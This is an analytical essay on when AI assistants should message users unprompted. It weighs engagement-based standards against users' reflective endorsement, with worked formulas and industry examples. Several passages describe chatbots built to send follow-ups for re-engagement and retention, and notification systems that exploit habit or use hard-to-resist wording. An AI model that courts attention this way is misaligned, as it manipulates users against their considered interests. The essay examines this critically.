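# Revealed or reflectively endorsed preferences as the standard for when an AI assistant should contact its user

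## How AI systems decide to message their users, and two ways to judge the decision

AI-initiated contact is a message, notification or call that an AI system sends to a user who has not asked for anything at that moment. For example, an assistant might read its user's email overnight and text at breakfast about an unpaid invoice. Software has sent unrequested notifications for decades, but programmers used to decide in advance what would trigger each one, such as a calendar alert set for fifteen minutes before a meeting. An assistant that runs on a language model can read most of what passes through a person's accounts and write a message about any of it. It can nearly always find something to mention, so its developers need a standard for when it should stay silent.

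One way to judge a message is by whether the user opens it, answers it, ignores it or mutes the sender. Another is by what the user thinks of it after some reflection. The two often agree, since people tend to open messages they are glad to have. They differ when someone keeps opening messages that they later describe as a waste of an evening. On a third view, the decision depends on the user's explicit permission, and neither their behaviour nor a guess about their considered opinion can substitute for it.

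### The steps of a contact decision

A language model produces text only when a program runs it, so for an AI to start contact, a program must run the model when the user has typed nothing. A timer or an event can trigger this. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can have a task run at a set time or in response to an app event, such as an incoming message or activity on a pull request (a proposed change to a piece of software). ChatGPT Pulse, an early product of this kind, ran on a timer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced it with the words "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". The technology news site VentureBeat relayed the company's account that each night the system went through a user's memory, chat history and feedback to learn what was relevant to them.

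Next the model drafts a message, using the developer's instructions and context the program gives it, such as recent email, the calendar and notes from earlier conversations. Some systems gather material first. OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, do what the company describes as proactive research. When a dot has no task, it reads the apps its user has connected, using tools that can look at an inbox but cannot change anything in it (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

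The system then has to decide whether to send the draft. Developers can use ordinary code that sends every finished draft, at most one a day, none after ten at night, or only those that a separate scoring program rates above some number. They can also leave the decision to the language model, with an instruction such as "write to the user only if something needs their attention". An engineer can read and change the standard when it is written in code, but the model's standard depends on how training has shaped its interpretation of a phrase like "needs their attention", which is much harder to inspect.

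These products also have safety checks, but a message can pass all of them and still not be worth reading. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) reports that an automatic classifier in Claude Duet looks for leaks of sensitive information and that the agent confirms important actions with the user. Approval rules even increase the number of messages, because an assistant that isn't allowed to request a refund on its own has to message its user for permission.

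In the last step, the program logs whether the user opened the message, replied, swiped it away or turned notifications off. The log can feed the assistant's memory, adjust the rule for sending, or help train a later model. It also feeds engagement metrics, which are measures of user activity such as open rate, reply rate or time spent. The program can log an open automatically, but it can record whether the user was glad of the message an hour later only if someone asks. Makers do ask to some extent. OpenAI invited Pulse users to tell the system what was useful, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* also mentions feedback, as well as a way to pause the dot. Repeated over weeks, these steps amount to a contact policy, the general rule by which a system decides when, how often and about what to message a user.

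### The assistants of autumn 2026

Four products brought this kind of contact to a wide public in 2026. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) gives a startup called Instinct much of the credit for starting the trend. Its founder, Noah Shinn, told *The Economist* that it works "in the way I believe we all want AI to act". Instinct messaged new users from the start to tell them what it could do for them. Siegler thinks this solved a real problem, since people who can ask an assistant for anything often cannot think what to ask, and those who arrive with one idea tend to stop using the assistant once they have tried it. Such messages both help users and keep them using the product, and an open rate does not distinguish between these effects.

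Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a process that starts with the user, who asks for an email or a good price on a purchase. Muse then makes a plan and carries it out once authorised. Muse also starts things itself. Siegler describes a feed of suggestions and more direct nudges, and reports that both Muse and dots were helpful without being irritating in early testing. Siegler's concern is that people will switch off an assistant that pushes too hard or reveals too much of the information it has. That risk limits pointless messages only loosely, because someone can find half of an assistant's messages pointless and still keep it for the other half.

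On 29 September OpenAI released dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". A month later it began letting them text their users, unprompted, with "updates that may be relevant for you", according to the 28 October entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and, across its plans, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives examples of what might prompt a dot to act, such as an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a television that now sells for $300 less than the user paid a few weeks earlier, or a clash in the schedule of a volunteer event. Reynar relays another example from the launch, in which a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication and the dot prepared the invoice, then sent it after he approved.

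These cases are easy because almost anyone would want to know about the invoice. But "may be relevant" covers much more than forgotten invoices, and the first users' reports suggest that the system largely decides what qualifies. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot on a whim and receiving notifications without entering anything further. Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about such agents, was amazed by what it picked out. This is retrospective endorsement, or approval given after the contact. Beyond setting up the dot, Ortiz had given no prior permission for those particular messages.

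Anthropic introduced Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for a limited group. The product page, *Claude Duet*, promises a brief every morning, after which the assistant "goes quiet until something needs you". As worded, that is a stricter test than relevance. The page's sample messages mostly meet it. For example, a café owner learns that a health permit needs approval and a $640 fee, and that a job candidate's competing offer expires at six that evening. But one message mentions that an espresso machine's installation has slipped by some days, adds that the timing still works, and asks for nothing. The owner might like to know this, but it is hard to say that it needs them. Dotson also reports that Duet may misjudge what is urgent and that it treats personal errands as less urgent because it is designed around work.

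The makers give relevance, help before the user asks, and need as the grounds for a message. None of these terms specifies how sure the system should be before it writes, or how to tell afterwards whether it was right.

### What a user wants, in four senses

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as opening, answering, ignoring or muting a message. The person may not have put it into words or even noticed it.

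A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, with or without much thought. For example, after a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers (2026) says in *ChatGPT Dots* that he wants to hear if something important happens and otherwise to "be left alone". Many users would probably say the same, but this preference leaves the system to work out what counts as important.

Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and unhurried thought. A stated preference does not require such thought. For example, someone who taps "allow" just to dismiss a dialog box has stated a preference about notifications without thinking about them. The definition includes approval that a person would give because most people never review their notifications, and for them the standard refers to a judgement that nobody has recorded.

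A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to check the phone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. Because people have such desires, someone can open every message and wish they didn't, without being confused or dishonest.

### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

The problem is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked out when a program should do something its user has not requested. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, offered to help, or prepared the appointment without asking.

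Horvitz treated this as a choice under uncertainty with four possible outcomes, since the program either acts or does not, and the user either has the goal in question or does not. The program weights each outcome's value by its probability and acts if acting has the higher expected value.

For messages the rule has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the user wants the message. Count silence as zero, let a wanted message be worth b, and let an unwanted one cost c. The expected value of sending is then

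p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is above zero exactly when

p > c / (b + c).

The fraction on the right is the send threshold. If a wanted message does as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the threshold is one half. Silence counts as zero, but b still includes the harm of not sending a message the user needed, because it measures how much better off they are with the message than without it. For a warning about a fraudulent payment, b might be 99 times c. The threshold would then be 0.01, and the assistant should send the warning even if 98 in 100 such warnings are false alarms.

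Horvitz's program, LookOut, could ask before acting, and a brief question on the screen barely disturbed someone already reading email. A messaging assistant mostly lacks this middle course, because asking "do you want to hear about this?" already interrupts the user. It can ask only in advance, about a kind of message. If the user agrees, this amounts to standing permission, which covers a defined kind of contact and which the user can withdraw.

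### Twenty evening messages

Suppose an assistant messages its user once an evening for 20 evenings. The user opens 18 of the messages. Later, looking back over all 20, they say 4 were worth having. Let b be 3 and c be 1, so one good message makes up for three pointless ones. The send threshold is 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.25.

If a wanted message is one that the user opens, the estimate of p is 18/20, or 0.90. This is far above the threshold, and each further message has an expected value of 0.90 × 3 − 0.10 × 1 = 2.6, so the assistant should keep sending them. If a wanted message is one that the user endorses afterwards, the estimate is 4/20, or 0.20. This is below the threshold, and each further message has an expected value of 0.20 × 3 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.2, so the assistant should stay silent. The two calculations use the same user, messages and formula, and differ only in the meaning of "wanted".

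It was easier to tell what the user wanted with LookOut, because Horvitz could check the program's estimate against whether the user went on to schedule a meeting. An evening message has no comparable test. The closest is whether the user opens it, but people usually open a message to find out whether they want it.

Better prediction would help an assistant follow either standard, but the two standards would still lead to different decisions. The 0.20 is only an average, and a capable assistant might learn to tell the 4 good messages from the other 16. If it sent just those 4, it would score 12 by the endorsement count, compared with −4 for sending all 20 and zero for sending none, so sending nothing is not always best under the endorsement standard. But an assistant that predicted opens perfectly would send 18 messages, 14 more than one that predicted endorsement perfectly.

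The values of b and c are also open to dispute. If b stays at 3 and c, the harm of an unwanted message, falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.14, and even the rule that counts endorsed messages sends every evening. The rule that counts opens would stop sending only if c rose above 27. A company that earns more when people return daily has a reason to set c low. A parent settling a child to sleep would set it high, and might set it low again an hour later. A maker that builds an assistant to treat personal errands as less urgent than work, as Dotson reports of Duet, has in effect chosen b for its users. Horvitz's formula doesn't specify who should choose these values.

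## The case for judging by what users respond to

On the revealed-preference view, users' behaviour determines which messages count as wanted in Horvitz's formula, and uninstalling the app is evidence just as opening a message is. People who hold this view think behaviour is better evidence than stated opinion, not just a substitute for it when nobody has time to ask, and that a company has no right to overrule it.

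### From shopping baskets to messages

The idea of revealed preference comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. In 1938 he set out to explain what consumers buy without assuming anything about their satisfaction, which nobody could measure. Suppose coffee costs £4 and tea £2, and a shopper spends £12 on two of each. One coffee and three teas would have cost £10, so the shopper could have afforded that basket but didn't choose it. The purchase therefore reveals a preference for two of each over one coffee and three teas.

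Samuelson also required people to choose consistently. If someone buys basket x at prices p when basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), they can later buy y at prices q only if x then costs more than y (q·x > q·y). Suppose coffee falls to £2, tea rises to £4, and the shopper now pays £14 for one coffee and three teas. The old basket would have cost only £12, so the two purchases cannot both come from one stable ranking. Purchases can therefore contradict the theory, even though it makes no claim about what the shopper thinks or feels. Wong, in *New theory*, quotes Samuelson's later report that the theory "included all the elements of the previous analysis". If so, economists could stop referring to satisfaction without losing any part of that analysis.

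The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this restraint in a 2005 essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*, when psychology and brain research were gaining influence in their field. They accepted that such research might be useful to economists, as the blog Noahpinion notes in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). But they held that economists should test their models against choices and should not act as therapists who correct what people choose. They were writing about how to do economics, so a product team that infers what users want from an open rate goes further than they did.

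Behaviour has real advantages as evidence about messages. There is a lot of it. Responding also takes time or attention. A user who reads a message at dinner gives up a minute of dinner, whereas ticking "very useful" on a form takes almost no effort and may only be polite. Behaviour can also clarify a vague stated preference. Hoeijmakers wanted to hear from his dot only if something important happened. The messages he opened over a month would give the dot a working definition of "important", probably more detailed than he could put into words.

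Judging by what users respond to also seems to spare the company from deciding what is good for them. A developer who withholds messages that a user reliably opens, on the grounds that the user would be better off without them, needs some theory of how that person should spend their time. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, criticises economists for a similar move. When people make choices that the standard theory rules out, these economists treat those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. The "inner rational agent" is the error-free chooser that this procedure assumes exists inside each person.

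That criticism applies to a developer who guesses at a user's considered opinion. It is weaker when the user has looked back over the messages and said which were worth having, since nobody then has to reconstruct that opinion. It also creates a problem for defenders of revealed preference, because Infante and colleagues start from findings that people's preferences are unstable and depend on context. If that is right, the messages users open or mute may not reveal a settled ranking either.

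### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo, a language-learning app, applied this standard on a large scale before assistants could write their own messages. It sends learners daily reminders to practise, which it picked at random from a pool of pre-written texts until about 2019. Its engineers then replaced the random choice with an algorithm that Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described in a 2020 paper. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains the algorithm for general readers. It is a bandit algorithm, a type named after the slot machine. Like a gambler facing a row of machines, it tries all the reminders, tracks how well each one works, and gradually moves to the better ones.

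Yancey and Settles counted a reminder as a success only if the learner finished a lesson within two hours of receiving it, so just opening the reminder did not count.

Raw success rates would mislead, because some learners practise whatever message they get. Suppose only people on long streaks can receive a certain reminder, and 60% of them then do a lesson, compared with 58% of similar people who receive any other reminder. A reminder for beginners might succeed only 22% of the time, against 20% for the alternatives, yet its relative effect would be larger, at 10% rather than about 3%. The algorithm therefore scores each reminder by comparing how often learners practise after receiving it with how often they practise when they could have received it but were sent a different one. The engineers calculated the first scores from about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

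They also found that a reminder persuades best when it is new to the learner. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best text and send it every day until it stopped working. Duolingo's subtracts a penalty that is largest just after the learner has seen a text and then fades:

adjusted score = s − g × 0.5^(d/h)

Here s is the text's usual score, g is the size of the penalty, d is the number of days since the learner last saw the text, and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. With invented values of 0.10 for s, 0.08 for g and ten days for h, the score falls to 0.02 straight after sending, then climbs to 0.06 after ten days and 0.08 after twenty. The engineers borrowed the curve's shape from Duolingo's model of how people forget words. The algorithm then picks at random among the texts that suit the learner that day, giving higher-scoring texts better odds, so that it keeps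 collecting data on the others.

In the live test, Yancey and Settles measured increases of 0.5% in daily active users and 2% in new-user retention over a strong baseline. These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of people, and Duolingo credits the algorithm with helping tens of thousands of new learners return.

Duolingo's reminder algorithm is about as favourable a case as there could be for the revealed-preference view, because people install the app to learn a language and the algorithm counts lessons. Even so, the algorithm chooses only which reminder to send and cannot choose to send none. A higher score therefore means that one reminder did better than another, and the learner might have preferred neither. Duolingo also acknowledges that most people have swiped a reminder away and probably felt a bit guilty, and the algorithm counts a lesson done out of guilt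 the same as one done with pleasure.

### What newer systems count

Later systems can decide not to notify the user. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at LinkedIn that considers one notification at a time and either pushes it to the phone, shows it as a badge on the app's icon, or doesn't send it. The model learns from predicted clicks and actual visits, minus a penalty for notification volume. In one-week tests on 2% of users, it produced 0.72% more sessions than the previous system while sending 1.68% fewer notifications. The click rate did not change significantly.

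The calculation now includes muting too. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions behind each push on Facebook, including how likely the user is to click, to open the app, and to turn pushes off because of this one. Companies have their own reason to avoid that last outcome. Yan points out in *Push Notifications* that when a user disables notifications, uninstalls the app or learns to ignore it, the company permanently loses the ability to reach them, even with messages they would have welcomed.

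Engineers at ByteDance have gone furthest in writing the trade-off down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe the software that decides when to notify users of Douyin, a video app with over a billion of them. One part of the system picks the next moment at which to consider a message, and another decides at that moment whether to send it. Both learn from a total of the form

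R = Σ (r⁺ − λ r⁻)

where r⁺ is a reward for the user becoming active, r⁻ stands for the user turning notifications off, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. It does the same job as the ratio of c to b in Horvitz's rule. In a 14-day test the system raised active days by 0.28% and cut the number of users revoking permission by 1.9%. It also spread messages out, with 36% fewer arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one, and the share of users who got more than 30 a day fell by 9%.

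So the standard does not inevitably lead to more messages, but the platform chooses the values in the formula. During training the engineers drew λ at random from between 0 and 1, so that they could adjust it later without retraining. If the two rewards share a scale, as the definitions suggest, then across that whole range losing someone's permission counts for no more than one day's visit. By Yan's reasoning it should count for a good deal more. A user who finds the messages irritating but never turns them off in the settings also adds nothing to r⁻. The standard therefore only partly spares a company from judging what is good for people, because the company must still choose which behaviour to count and how heavily.

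### What an open can show

Samuelson's shopper sees the goods and the prices before buying. Someone who opens a message gives it their attention before knowing whether it is worth it. They may open it out of curiosity, out of habit, or because a line like "there is a problem with your account" would make most people look.

Wording alone can change how often users click. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that rewrites the text of push notifications and a second model that selects the versions most likely to appeal. In a live test, the click rate on the replaced texts rose by 14%. The new texts may have described their contents better, or they may just have been harder to resist, and we can't tell which from the click rate.

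Defenders can answer that a click is a poor measure of response and that better ones exist. Kuaishou, another Chinese video app, tried adding what people did after the click to a system that had learned from clicks alone. According to *HGenPush* (2026), the share of videos that users watched to the end rose by 0.9%, and the forwarding rate rose by 7.6%. An assistant can measure response even better, because its messages often propose something. When the tester in Reynar's account approved the invoice his dot had drafted, that was a much stronger response than glancing at a notification. Defenders can add that curiosity wears off, because by the nineteenth message from the same sender a person knows roughly what to expect.

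That last reply is weaker than it looks, because someone can know exactly what to expect, open every message for good reason, and still wish that none had come. Suppose one message in five is worth 4 to a user who reads it and the rest are worth nothing. Each buzz of the phone takes away 0.9 by breaking the user's concentration, whether or not they look, and opening the message takes away another 0.1. Once the phone has buzzed, the 0.9 is already lost and opening has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a user who is neither weak-willed nor confused opens every time. But the message as a whole has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2, the same loss per message as in the example of the twenty evenings. The message removed the option the user liked best, an undisturbed evening, so their behaviour shows only how they rank the options that remained.

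Samuelson's theory doesn't justify going beyond that, since it compares a chosen basket with others the shopper could have bought. Muting does make silence an option again, but usually only for good and bad messages together. In this example, the user would mute if they had no better option. If a good message were worth 6 instead of 4, they would keep the whole stream, including the four in five messages they would rather not receive.

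There is a technical answer to part of this problem, which is to withhold messages at random and see what difference they make. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram did so with a daily digest of friends' stories. Its earlier model sent the digest to people who were likely to click, and many of them were active users who would have seen the stories anyway. The engineers dropped half of the eligible digests at random and used the results to estimate, for each user i,

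u = Pr(active | send) − Pr(active | drop).

A digest that raises one person's chance of using Instagram from 94% to 95% has a u of 0.01, while one that raises another person's chance from 25% to 40% has a u of 0.15, so the system sends to the second person first. Instagram substantially cut the number of digests it sent and saw no fall in engagement, which is a gain for the people it stopped bothering.

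The method compares a message with silence by which leads to more activity, but the user never gets to choose between them. It even favours messages to people who would otherwise have stayed away. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that the Douyin system becomes more likely to send a push when a normally active user has not appeared by night, because it predicts a larger effect. That person may have forgotten about the app, or may have decided to spend the evening without it. On a strict revealed-preference view, staying away all day is also behaviour, and it is odd to treat it as a reason to send a message.

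### When earlier messages count as an invitation

An assistant has more behaviour to learn from than a video app does, because its users write to it. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that Meta was training customisable chatbots to send follow-up messages after a conversation. The bots came from AI Studio, where users can build AI characters. One of them, the Maestro of Movie Magic, might write to ask about a favourite new soundtrack (TechCentral.ie, 2025). According to guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm working on the project, the messages would "provide value for users" and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention" (quoted in Engadget, *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*).

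Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing follow-up messages from its chatbots. According to *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report, a bot could send a follow-up only within 14 days after the user had started a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that period. The Decoder adds that the bot got one attempt and had to stop if the user did not answer. These accounts describe a test in mid-2025 and don't establish that the same rule still applies to any of Meta's chatbots.

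The rule applies revealed preference fairly carefully. It treats five messages as evidence that the user wants to hear from the bot, and it ends the follow-ups if the user ignores one. Shopping apps rarely stop after the first ignored notification. The rule's weak point is the inference from the five messages. People write to a chatbot when they have a moment and something to say, and a few of those five may only be attempts to get the bot to understand the first. Talking to a shop assistant for ten minutes doesn't reveal a wish for a phone call the following week. A defender would reply that a single follow-up is a way to find out without bothering the user much, and for one bot that seems right. It is more of a bother for someone who has tried a dozen characters in a fortnight, since each may write once.

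### Does engagement correct itself over time?

Much of the criticism so far concerns quick responses. Defenders reply that people who find messages annoying will eventually visit less, mute more or leave. They argue that a company that measures engagement over a long enough period will therefore learn to send only what people value, and the two standards will recommend much the same messages.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Facebook. Around 2022, a team of data scientists at Meta published the results of an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. The blogger exde601e (2023) quotes their account in *Analytics at Meta*. At first these users visited Facebook less. The team suspected that more satisfied users would come back, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year these users were using Facebook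 more than they would have with the usual number of notifications. They were also more satisfied. The quoted passages don't give the size of the early loss or the later gain, so it is hard to know how much it would take to turn a loss into a gain elsewhere.

Meta's result is still important because the short-run and long-run measures pointed in opposite directions, and the long-run one agreed with what users said. But almost no one runs a test for a year. The LinkedIn tests lasted one week and the Douyin test two. If Meta's team had stopped that early, they would have recorded a loss and probably gone back to sending more notifications. Doyle, another blogger who discusses the experiment, thinks most companies lack the patience to wait that long. Early gains can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that one way of training their model sharply increased active days at first, but the gain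 later shrank to almost nothing. They blame biased training data rather than tired users.

Facebook's experiment is also difficult to use in defence of engagement as a standard, because the team's example of notifications worth sending was those it predicted users would rate five out of five in a survey. The experiment shows that a policy informed by users' opinions can also win on engagement after a year. A system that looked only at engagement might not have found the same policy, because the gains came only after months of losses. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) suggests how such systems tend to go wrong. Models that learned from clicks and time spent kept choosing the same friends and the same kinds of post, until the notifications could feel like spam and people became more likely to turn them off. The engineers corrected this by hand,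 adding a multiplier that lowered the score of any notification similar to a recent one. This led to fewer notifications and a higher click rate.

Long-run correction also depends on annoyed users leaving, and they may not. If users stay for a year, that is good evidence that the messages weren't bad enough to drive them away and that more than novelty brought them back. It is much weaker evidence that the messages were worth having, because by then users may check the app out of habit. An assistant that holds someone's calendar, email and half-finished errands is also a nuisance to replace, and replacing it gets harder each month.

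Defenders can fairly say that a habit is not proof of a problem, since people brush their teeth out of habit and are right to. Someone who opens the morning brief without thinking may have decided long ago that it is useful, and could uninstall the app in seconds if they came to resent it. A company could distinguish this user from one who is merely stuck in a routine by stopping the messages for a random group and seeing who looks for them. Facebook's experiment came close to this, and the team attributed the eventual gain to people visiting without being prompted. Such visits are better evidence than those that follow a notification, but a strong enough habit also produces unprompted visits.

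## The case for judging by what users endorse on reflection

Someone who returns to an app every day out of habit may be glad of it or may wish they could stop. On the reflective-endorsement view, this difference should decide whether an assistant writes to them. Whether the user opens and answers messages matters only as evidence of what they would approve of on reflection. Defenders can draw on Harry Frankfurt's account of how a person can act on a desire they disown, and on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that no single ranking of preferences can describe everything a person wants.

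### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt set out his account in 1971 in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read a message. People have many at once, and most never lead to action. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that does move them to act, and a second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them.

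Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who share the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's term for a creature with desires but no second-order volitions. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. An observer who recorded only how often each man took the drug could not tell them apart.

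A log of opened messages doesn't show whether users endorse opening them. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines each open 18 of 20 evening messages while putting a child to bed. All three want to read the messages and also want to give the child their full attention. Ruth wishes she acted on the second desire. She puts her phone in a drawer but fetches it when it buzzes. Tom has never thought about it. Ines likes being reachable and would turn up the volume if she started missing messages. An assistant that counts opens will keep writing to all three. One that follows what they endorse on reflection will stop writing to Ruth and keep writing to Ines. Tom is a harder case because he has no view to follow, so the assistant would have to work out what he would think if he considered the matter.

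Frankfurt's account doesn't depend on irresistible cravings, so it can apply to Ruth even though, as a defender of revealed preference might object, she isn't an addict and could mute the assistant tonight. Frankfurt also describes a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work but may find that another desire moves him instead. Ruth's will differs from the will she wants if, when her phone buzzes, her desire to check it is stronger than the desire she wants to act on.

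A user can wish a message had never come without having this kind of inner conflict. Once the buzz has broken their concentration, they may have good reason to open the message and no objection to wanting to read it. Ruth objects both to the message and to her own wish to read it. The message fails the standard of reflective endorsement in both cases, so the standard is wider than Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires.

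### Rankings of rankings

Sen made a related argument about standard economic theory, which gives each person one preference ordering and uses it to represent their interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, Sen wrote that someone with no use for the differences between these "must be a bit of a fool".

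Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two ways people depart from self-interest. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own, as when a friend's distress is upsetting. In commitment, a person chooses something they believe will leave them worse off than an available alternative. A user who answers an AI companion's message because ignoring it would feel rude may be acting from something like commitment, in which case the reply is poor evidence that the message did them any good. As Martins summarises Sen's view, a single preference ordering could describe such a person only if all their motives happened to produce the same ranking.

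Sen's proposal was to add metarankings, which are rankings of a person's rankings. Ruth, for example, might rank three contact policies differently depending on what she has in mind:

| What the ranking reflects | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does at eight in the evening | a message every night | a weekly summary | no messages |
| How she feels the next morning | a weekly summary | no messages | a message every night |
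| What she thinks she owes her child | no messages | a weekly summary | a message every night |

Suppose she would most like to live by the next-morning ranking, then by the one about her child, and least of all by the one her evening behaviour follows. The assistant should then send a weekly summary. Her open rate reveals only the ranking she puts last. A metaranking also contains more information than one of Frankfurt's volitions, because it gives a second choice for someone who cannot live by the first. Edelman, who cites Sen, likewise wants economists to collect information about people's values beyond revealed preference.

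The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned a similar idea into a test for policy. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, which Infante and colleagues quote, they say that their recommendations should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria in which customers tend to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on where she puts the food.

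An assistant's maker likewise has to set some initial number of messages, even if that number is zero, and many users will keep that setting. The maker therefore cannot justify its default by pointing out that most users left it alone. Thaler and Sunstein would want it to consider which default its users would judge better for them.

The reflective judgement could be the one a user actually gives after looking back over a month of messages. Thaler and Sunstein often mean something more demanding, the choice a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Nobody has ever been in that condition, so someone else has to work out what such a person would choose.

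### Endorsing a message and endorsing a policy

A user can endorse a single message, as Ortiz did with the notifications that the dot picked out, or a whole contact policy. A user can endorse one without endorsing the other, and defenders of reflective endorsement have good reasons to care more about the policy.

The main reason to judge by what users endorse on reflection is that they can consider a rule for interruptions in advance, at a time they choose, while an undisturbed evening is still an option. They can't do this with an individual message, because by the time they know what it says, it has already interrupted them.

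A policy can also be worth keeping even if most of the messages it sends are not useful. A sensible person would keep fraud warnings even if 98 in 100 were false alarms, because a real warning matters so much more than a false one. An assistant that learned from ratings of each message, without accounting for the stakes, would stop sending them.

The opposite can happen as well. Suppose each message is worth 1 to a user, but interruptions get worse as they accumulate, so that n messages in a day have a total cost of 0.1 × n². The day's messages are then worth

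n − 0.1 × n².

A single message is worth 0.9, so a user who rates each message as though it were the only one will approve of them all. Five in a day are worth 2.5 in total, the most this user can get. Twelve are worth −2.4, so the user would have been better off with none.

Ratings of past messages also leave out those the assistant withheld. A user cannot regret missing a warning they never knew about, but they can consider which messages a rule would withhold. Ratings made in hindsight also depend partly on luck. If a dull message happens to lead to a pleasant phone call, the user may be glad they received it without wanting more like it.

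People can, however, agree to a policy without knowing what it will do. Many people would approve of Hoeijmakers's wish to hear only if something important happened, and they would also approve of many incompatible ways of carrying it out. A user's approval means more if they have also seen what the policy would have sent them last month. But approval still isn't the same as permission, and people who insist on explicit permission object that the endorsement standard lets an assistant follow a policy its user would approve of but has never authorised.

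### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Both companies have published statements that reject engagement as a goal in itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It says Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude for a piece of code they have no wish to learn to write, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

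The constitution comes close to naming the reflective-endorsement standard, but it also gives Claude some room to judge for itself. Claude may treat reliance differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest, and a person's interest isn't always what they would endorse on reflection. Someone might think carefully and still prefer an AI companion to the effort of meeting people. The constitution's warning against paternalism and its instruction to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives are meant to limit Claude's discretion.

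Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds value to their lives and not out of compulsion. In Frankfurt's terms, Claude's users should not include unwilling addicts. These passages on engagement and reliance cover interactions with Claude and people's reasons for returning to it, but they set no rule for when Claude should write first. The comparison could be extended to that question, since friends do call unasked. But calling takes up a friend's own time, which tends to limit how often they call, and an assistant has no such limit. The constitution also says that more detailed guidance is likely for settings where Claude works with greater autonomy.

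OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) takes a similar position on attention. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

The following month, OpenAI announced Pulse, which provides morning updates, but neither measure works well for messages the system starts. A user who gets an unrequested message didn't come for anything, so the first measure, whether they did what they came for, doesn't apply. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness when people come on their own, but a message can produce them directly. Suppose 40 of 100 users open ChatGPT one morning because they have a question. If a morning message brings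 in 25 more, daily return rises from 40% to 65%, whether or not those 25 were glad to get the message.

OpenAI's statement introduces one kind of unrequested message, a reminder to take a break during a long session. The sample reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It appears inside a conversation that the user began, and the statement sets no standard for messages sent outside a conversation.

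The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as covering how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely across the queries people put to them. That description is about responding to queries, not about messages the assistant starts, though a principle about respecting users' freedom might well apply to those too.

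### Why should a second-order desire win?
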